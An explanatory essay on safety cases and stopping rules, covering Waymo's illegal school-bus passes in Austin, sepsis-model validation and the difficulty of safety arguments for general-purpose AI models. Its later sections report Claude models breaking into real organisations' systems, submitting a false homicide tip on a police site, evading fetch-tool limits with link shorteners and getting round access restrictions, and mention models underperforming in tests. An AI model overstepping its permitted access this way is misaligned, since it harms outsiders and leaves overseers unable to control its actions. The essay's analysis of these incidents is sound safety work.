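Suppose the invented taxis meet 2,000 stopped school buses a week, and the company claims in its safety case that they illegally pass no more than one in 10,000, or one every five weeks. The company adopts a rule that after two illegal passes in one week, the taxis stay off the road during school-bus hours until engineers have found the cause. If the claim is true, the rule will cause a false alarm about once in 57 school weeks. If an update makes illegal passes ten times as frequent, the rule has an 84% chance of stopping the taxis within two weeks.

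The rule should also cover how the suspension ends. To show with 95% confidence that the repaired taxis pass fewer than one bus in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 encounters without a pass, in tests or with safety drivers on board. Setting that number beforehand makes it harder for managers to accept a few good days as proof.

### School buses in Austin

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. Waymo's cars usually slowed or stopped, but some then drove past. In a recall report filed in December 2025 and published by NHTSA, Waymo traced this to a feature that keeps its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The software treated the waiting car as a possible obstruction to the bus and moved the car on.

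The feature was old, but the fault appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by then, but that record showed little about how the new software would behave around a school bus.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, although the police had issued no citation. In October, engineers looking into a rising number of passes found the cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee ordered an urgent fix, which reached the cars between 5 and 17 November. The Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles, which already had the new software.

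A small first stage might easily have missed the fault. Waymo knew of 12 related citations between 25 September and 14 November, when its cars were covering about 2 million miles a week, according to NHTSA (2025). At that rate of one citation every 1.2 million miles, a stage of 500,000 miles would have had about a one-in-three chance of producing even one. There were certainly more passes than citations. Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, expects that the same thing happened unseen in places without such cameras.

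In a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), Austin ISD's lawyers told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed 19 school buses since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. Five of the passes came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some of the five may have involved cars that did not yet have the update, but the passes continued after every car had it.

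In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars. Even if each car had approached a bus every two minutes, the test would have produced 240 encounters, enough to rule out only failure rates above about one in 80. Two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and by mid-January the total was 24.

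One of the January cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. Other drivers went past. The car sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out.

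The software fix could not have prevented this, because the car had stopped correctly and a remote worker released it. A wrong "no" from remote staff sends a car past children, while a wrong "yes" only delays a few cars. An indicator that counted both errors together would hide how many were dangerous. Waymo could require a second worker to confirm every "no", or keep the car stopped for as long as its own sensors detect a stop arm.

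The NTSB and NHTSA are still investigating. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB added another pass, on 25 March, to its inquiry. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new investigation, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency found most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix was inadequate. It also keeps the total number of incidents confidential, as the blog Bot Mutiny notes in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders cannot calculate a rate.

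Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citations since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. That is about 20 weeks of school, excluding the summer holiday. At the earlier rate of 1.5 a week, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 passes in that time. Unless the cars have been avoiding buses or the cameras have stopped working, this is good evidence of a large improvement in Austin. The improvement came months after Waymo first said it had solved the problem.

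### Whether Waymo should have stopped

The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it said its recent fixes were sufficient. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as later saying that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that the company was confident its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimates that the cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school-bus rules. Both claims could be true, since a car may break the rule more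 often and still be better at avoiding a child, but neither side has published enough data to settle the question.

Waymo had some reason to keep driving. Suppose Austin accounted for a tenth of its 2 million miles a week, and half of those miles carried passengers who would otherwise have taken a human-driven car. The hours in the district's letter make up about a quarter of the week. At the injury rates Waymo reports for all its cities, stopping in those hours would have caused one additional injury crash about every 16 weeks and prevented about 24 illegal passes in the same period. Judged only by the number of injuries, the suspension would have been worthwhile if more than one pass in 24 injured someone. None of the 24 passes recorded by mid-January injured anyone, but 24 passes are too few to rule out a chance of injury as high as one in eight.

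A calculation like this counts an injury to a child struck while leaving a school bus the same as any other injury. It also assumes that Waymo had to choose between normal service and none. Koopman points out that the company could have put safety drivers in the cars during school hours, or kept the cars away from school buses by using the apps that track them. Either would have kept most of the benefit.

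Waymo has restricted its service in other circumstances, limiting driving in flood-prone places and, according to NHTSA, restricting freeway driving after cars entered closed construction zones. It may have had good reasons for treating school buses differently, but it has not published the conditions under which it suspends service. Koopman wants people outside the company to take part in such decisions. He also suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, under which repeated dangerous violations would force the fleet to stop or to avoid the situations where they occurred.

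### Medical software

A hospital that installs predictive software has the same problem as the taxi company entering a new city, because a model that worked on one group of patients may do badly on another. The standard warning is a 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. In it, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested a model from Epic, a health records software company, that hundreds of American hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

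One common score for such a model is the chance that it gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher risk rating than one who does not. Guessing would score 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the model scored 63% over 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all stays. About one alert in eight was correct. Part of the gap in scores may come from different definitions of sepsis, but definitions also vary between hospitals.

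A hospital can test a sepsis model on its own patients without putting them at extra risk. It runs the model with the alerts hidden from doctors, then compares the predictions with what happened to the patients. In Michigan, about 7% of stays involved sepsis, so 700 stays would have included about 50 cases. That is enough to distinguish a model that catches a third of cases from one that catches 60%. A car company can run new software in the background while a person drives, but it won't see how other road users would have reacted to the software's choices.

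Updates raise a further problem, since a regulator that approved one version has not examined the next. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a *predetermined change control plan*. Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test each one, and the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application, but any other significant change still needs one. A similar plan for driverless cars could commit a company to testing every update against stopped school buses, with a pass mark that the regulator has seen.

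Such plans cover changes that the maker chooses to make to the software, not changes in a hospital's patients, equipment or record-keeping. They also apply only to products that the FDA reviews, and hospitals had adopted Epic's model without FDA clearance. Monitoring in hospitals remains uneven. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey in which 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked their accuracy on local data, and 44% had checked them for bias. In September 2025 the FDA was still asking the public for practical ways to measure how AI-enabled devices perform in use and to detect when they get worse.

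### Testing on people who did not agree to it

Critics of driverless taxis describe their release as an experiment on the public without the protections of a drug trial. Patients in a trial sign a consent form, and an independent committee can recommend stopping it early, but the children getting off buses in Austin had neither protection. Staged release makes the critics' description more apt, because its purpose is to learn from what happens.

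Defenders of testing on public roads reply that some risks cannot be found any other way, because nobody can stage every rare event and some problems appear only with hundreds of cars in a real city. They add that teenagers learn to drive on public roads without pedestrians' permission. A reader of Koopman's essay said that most drivers commit several violations a day, and asked whether many fewer deaths would justify a car that is worse in a few rare situations.

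The comparison with teenagers is limited because a learner's bad habit affects one car, while a software fault can affect thousands. But the reply is right about unknown hazards, since refusing all public use until a company had found them would mean refusing it forever. It is much less convincing for school buses, which run on known routes at known times. A company can also borrow one, so Waymo could have tested the August release around stopped buses before sending it to the fleet. The four-hour test in December shows that a short trial may not be enough, but a longer one, or some weeks with safety drivers on board, would have put fewer children at risk than learning about the fault from citations.

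Nobody could ask every pedestrian in a city for consent, but an elected authority can decide on their behalf if it knows what the company has not yet been able to test and has the power to stop the service. People who bear the risk of undiscovered faults can also expect every company to learn from each fault that is found. Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* describes how a Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian in 2023, tried to pull over, and dragged her 20 feet. Eight months later, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier, also tried to pull over, and pushed the barrier along five parked vehicles. Bauranov wants NHTSA to have powers like those of the aviation regulator, so that when one company's cars show a dangerous behaviour, every operator must test for it and correct it by a deadline.

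## General-purpose AI models, which have no fixed operating environment

A general-purpose AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude, can write software, answer medical questions, draft contracts and operate websites. Customers use it in ways its developer never planned, and their requests change as they discover what it can do. To define the model's operating environment, the developer would have to describe almost everything people do with a computer, whereas a driverless taxi company can at least name the city where its cars will drive.

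### Which steps carry over

A developer can still list hazards, set an acceptance criterion, run tests, write down its safety argument, release the model in stages and monitor it in use. The usual statistical methods also work for common harms. If a developer checks 3,000 randomly chosen coding tasks from one week and finds none in which the model deleted a customer's files by mistake, it can be 95% confident that this happened in fewer than one task in 1,000 that week. The rate could be higher a month later if customers have given the model access to more of their files.

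Operating limits are hard to apply to general-purpose models. A developer can withhold some tools, ban some customers and train its model to refuse some requests. But these limits work only if someone or something recognises a forbidden use, and a person who wants help with a break-in can describe it as a security test. If the developer lets users download the model, users can also train it to stop refusing.

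Only some uses of AI have a human benchmark. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a government that uses AI to evaluate tenders. Officials could compare the system's choices with their own earlier ones, but they may not know how many of those were right. For many other uses, such as giving health advice to millions of strangers, no single human activity is an obvious comparison.

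The gravest harms, such as an epidemic that someone starts with a model's help, have no record from which to estimate a rate. Developers and regulators have therefore looked for criteria that do not depend on such an estimate.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The safety frameworks of several leading developers rely on *capability thresholds*. A threshold describes an ability that calls for stronger protections, such as being able to substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If tests show that a new model has reached the threshold, the developer adds protections, such as filters that block dangerous requests and better security against model theft.

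Testers can measure a capability by giving the model a task, but the result may not show whether a model near a capability threshold has crossed it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections as a precaution because it had not determined whether the model had reached the company's capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A capability threshold also does not account for exposure. If ten times as many people try to misuse a model, the risk rises about tenfold, even though the model's capabilities have not changed.

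A *risk threshold* would limit the harm itself. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung give the example of limiting how far a model may raise the probability that criminals cause a stated amount of economic damage. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and then base most decisions on the capability thresholds.

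Suppose a regulator allows each model a one in 10,000 chance per year of enabling an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year, half of what the European figure allows the hypothetical taxi fleet. Many people, though, would consider 1,000 deaths at once worse than the same number spread over time. A year without an attack would be almost no evidence that a model met the limit, because even a model with 100 times the permitted risk would have a 99% chance of such a year. Confirming the limit from experience alone would require 30,000 models to each run for a year without enabling an attack.

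Analysts would have to estimate the risk by multiplying estimates of how many people will try to cause harm, how much the model will help them and how often they will succeed. If each estimate is too low by a factor of ten, the result is too low by a factor of 1,000. Unlike a capability threshold, a numerical limit would still require a regulator to state how much risk it accepts.

### The EU's acceptance criteria

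The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in final form in July 2025, gives providers one way to comply. Its drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The code's safety chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a provider that signs it to:

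- define measurable tiers for each main systemic risk in terms of what models can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached
- explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and justify that method
- leave a safety margin for tests that underestimate the model, later improvements to it, and users who get round the protections
- proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and otherwise restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add protections and assess the risks again

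A provider assessing cyberattack risk, for example, might place a model in the first tier if it saves experts time, in the second if it lets an untrained person attack a small business, and in the third if it can break into a well-defended network by itself. The provider would then say what protections each tier requires. It must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far.

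The provider must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but may use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers. Before release, it must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies its decision and lists the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This last requirement is valuable in an open environment because it gives the provider and the regulator specific conditions to watch for.

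The code leaves providers to decide how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees an advantage in making them set their criteria beforehand, because they then cannot adjust their tolerance to suit a particular release. This protection is incomplete, because a provider may update its framework as long as it records how and why. Two providers could also follow the code and accept very different levels of risk.

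### An inability argument

An *inability argument* aims to show that a model cannot do a particular harmful thing, and so cannot do it for any user in any environment. If the argument succeeds, nobody has to describe the environment. Lee and colleagues discuss a template by Goemans and colleagues that applies this reasoning to cyberattacks.

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model cannot enable an untrained person to break into the control system of a regional water supply. The argument might have these steps:

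1. *Routes to harm.* Security experts list the ways such a person could use the model and conclude that every route requires finding a new flaw in well-maintained software.
2. *Test tasks.* The experts design tasks that are somewhat easier than finding such a flaw, so that a model that fails them should also fail in reality.
3. *Serious attempts.* Testers give the model good tools, plenty of time and skilled instructions, and they switch off its refusals, because determined users will try to do the same.
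4. *Result.* The model fails every task by a wide margin.
5. *Conclusion.* The model cannot supply the help that the attacker needs.

The first step of the argument still depends on the model's environment. If the model can write an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password, the attacker may not need a new flaw, and the test results become irrelevant. Users may also find a better way of prompting the model, or connect it to a tool that did not exist during the tests. The model might also perform worse in a test than it could, a possibility that Anthropic examined in its 2025 pilot risk report.

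Testers also infer that a model "cannot" do a task from a sample of attempts, which can only put an upper limit on its success rate. If the model fails all 300 attempts at tasks as hard as the real one, testers can be 95% confident that it succeeds less than 1% of the time. But an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If attackers make 10,000 attempts a year and the developer wants no more than a 1% chance that any of them succeeds, the success rate must be below one in a million. To show that with the same confidence, testers would need about 3 million attempts, all of them failures.

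Failure at much easier tasks is more convincing. Suppose the model completes half of the tasks that take an expert two hours, while the water supply attack would take an expert 80 hours. The gap is a factor of 40, or 5.3 doublings. If the length of task that new models can complete doubles every four months, the gap will close in about 21 months. If users can also find tools that let the model handle tasks four times as long, it will close in about 13 months. The developer should abandon the argument well before then, because an attacker may accept far less than a 50% chance of success.

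An inability argument fails when a model does what it supposedly cannot. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic can no longer argue that those models cannot break into computers at all, though it could still argue that they cannot break into better-defended targets.

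A developer that can no longer make this argument can try to show that refusals and filters prevent misuse, or that the model has no tendency to cause harm on its own initiative. It can also argue that people or other software will monitor the model and stop it before it causes harm.

### Published risk reports

Anthropic has published several arguments of this general kind, which it calls risk reports. It argued in the 2025 pilot report that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of *sabotage*, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report left out harm in which people's malicious intentions play a central part, so readers could not use it to judge whether the models were safe from misuse by criminals.

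METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a separate team inside Anthropic both reviewed the pilot report. They agreed with its risk estimate but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. Their agreement is useful evidence, but reviewers can accept a conclusion for reasons missing from the written argument, and later readers cannot check those reasons.

In February 2026 Anthropic followed with a report on Claude Opus 4.6, in which it called the risk "very low but not negligible", as quoted in the blog post *Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report* (SolaScript, 2026). Because this verdict comes without a number or a stated limit, two readers could agree with it and still disagree about whether to release the model.

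Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) concerns a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It sets out specific pathways to harm and then examines evidence from earlier models, training and tests. Some of the tests measure capabilities a saboteur would need, such as keeping secrets and reasoning in ways people cannot follow. Even a report about a very capable model can therefore argue partly from what the model cannot do.

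Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet, meaning its behaviour came closest to what the company intended. But it was also more capable than earlier models, and people used it more autonomously, which could offset the improvement in alignment. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often per task but carries out ten times as many tasks without supervision, it will misbehave five times as often in total. Anthropic also warned that the model sometimes took "concerning actions" to get round obstacles to finishing a task, and that its skill with software made it better at getting round restrictions.

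### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, sorts Claude's unintended actions into four kinds. The table pairs each kind with an assumption on which the safety of such work depends.

| What Claude did | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|
| Exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | Claude uses a website only as its owner intends |
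| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Claude stops before an action that affects other people |
| Got round a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee | Claude treats a barrier as a reason to stop |
| Used link-shortening services to evade limits in its tool for fetching pages | The tool's limits control what Claude can do on the web |

The best-known case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police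 on 7 October, nearly 12 weeks later.

A capability threshold could not have prevented this, because filling in a web form requires no dangerous ability. The harm came from taking an ordinary action on an unsuitable page. Suppose one page in 10,000 has a form where a false entry could hurt someone. A tester who tried 300 random pages beforehand would have a 97% chance of finding no such form, but about ten would come up in a run of 100,000 tasks. The company would do better to block all submissions to real sites than to try to list the dangerous forms.

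In other cases, the developers had described the environment incorrectly. In the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the four break-ins, the instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. The error explains how the models could reach real systems, but only partly explains why they went ahead, because Anthropic also found biased reasoning and recklessness in their behaviour. Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

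A correct description was not enough either. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 36%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. This rate comes from one type of exercise with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off, so it is not an estimate for ordinary customer use.

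Finding such incidents afterwards is difficult too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three of the break-ins. The fourth was in a set of transcripts that this search had missed. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The second search found all four known incidents and no others as severe. This does not rule out others, because a search that misses half of such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four.

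Anthropic says the cases in its October report had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. Even so, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company has turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is confident that it can control its agents. Anthropic also said its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as web search and computer use. Turning off the internet protects outsiders during tests, but customers use Claude on live websites, and tests on an offline copy of the web may not reveal how it will behave there.

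### Acceptable misalignment

If a developer cannot prevent every such action, it needs a way to decide which ones people can tolerate. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) address this question for robots that keep learning after release. They argue that full alignment with human values is impossible because people disagree about which values to include and who should choose them, values change over time, and engineers may be unable to teach a machine every exception to them. Even a very closely aligned robot could learn something unacceptable, so making it as aligned as possible is not enough.

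They compare the problem to building a playground. Some children will fall whatever the builders do, but builders can limit the height and soften the ground. Misalignment is acceptable, on this view, only if the residual risk meets three conditions:

- *Limited.* There are credible limits on the harm, taking into account how many people it could affect, how vulnerable they are and whether anyone could repair the damage.
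- *Justified.* The decision to tolerate the risk can stand up in public, including on who bears it, who accepted it and who can obtain redress.
- *Modifiable.* People can revise the judgement when circumstances change.

To meet these conditions, they propose introducing robots in stages. Developers first explain what a robot can and cannot do, and experts then decide where it is suitable. Next, the robot works in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, where supervisors can stop unwanted behaviour. People may use it at home only after this stage.

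In the Philadelphia case, the three conditions identify problems that a count of harm would miss. Even if the false tip did little damage, the risk was not credibly limited in advance, because random selection could have led Claude to a more sensitive form. The risk was also hard to justify, since the police and the victims' families had not agreed to take part and gained nothing from the test. Anthropic did revise its judgement when it turned off internet access, but only after the harm had happened.

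The conditions are harder to apply to a model's general release. Van Lier and colleagues leave systems based on language models to future work, and their stages depend on features that such models often lack. A panel of experts can judge whether a robot suits a museum, but it cannot examine every use of a model that millions of people adopt within weeks. If people can download the model, its developer cannot recall the copies, even if it later decides that the model is not safe enough.

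Van Lier and colleagues also want people to be able to anticipate roughly what a robot can and cannot do, as they do with animals. A dog may behave unpredictably, but its owner knows it cannot open a bank account. Being similarly confident about a general-purpose model requires an inability argument, which weakens with each new version.

They also do not say how small a risk must be. They write that a low probability does not make a catastrophic harm acceptable. This is a sound warning against relying on averages, but taken literally it would rule out any model with even a remote chance of contributing to a catastrophe. If they mean that the probability must be extremely low, someone still has to choose the limit.

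### Do safety cases suit these models?

The main objection to making a safety case for a general-purpose model is that a safety case covers a stated use in a stated environment, and such a model has neither. Lee and colleagues identify three further difficulties. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, and sometimes only after release. Evaluators often lack a reliable standard of correct behaviour, so they can show only that a system is no worse than whatever it replaces. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may also find that the model has changed without notice.

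These difficulties weaken the usual method of arguing for safety, which divides a broad claim into narrower ones. Engineers can divide the claim that a taxi is safe into claims about its brakes, sensors and software, and test each against a specification. Nobody wrote a specification for each of a language model's abilities, and testers cannot yet trace most of its behaviour to identifiable parts. A tidy diagram of claims might therefore give a regulator more confidence than the evidence supports. So might a proof about a mathematical model of the world, if that model omits most of what users do.

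Lee and colleagues still favour safety cases. Much of the debate about AI concerns harms that nobody has yet observed, and they argue that a safety case forces people to state their claims, evidence and what they are comparing the system with. They propose updating the case as new test results and operating data arrive, having an independent body check it, and keeping approved versions in a registry so that regulators can trace changes. Frequent updates would help with known hazards, but automatically adding each new test result would not reveal that a test was missing.

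Their argument is strongest for a particular product. A department that uses a model to rank tenders can say who will use it, what documents it will read and which decisions officials must make themselves. The department can also keep the model off the open web, and then it doesn't need to show that the model would behave well there. The developer's case has to cover every customer and, once an inability argument has failed, include claims about how those customers will behave.

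The EU code only partly reflects this division. It applies to models rather than the products that other companies build with them, but developers are also meant to consider the software into which customers may foreseeably integrate a model. Companies will therefore have to share some of the necessary information with each other. The department could require its supplier to give notice of every new version and rerun 500 past tenders with it before accepting it. If the new version ranked a different bidder first in 40 of them, officials could examine those 40 before the model influenced another contract.
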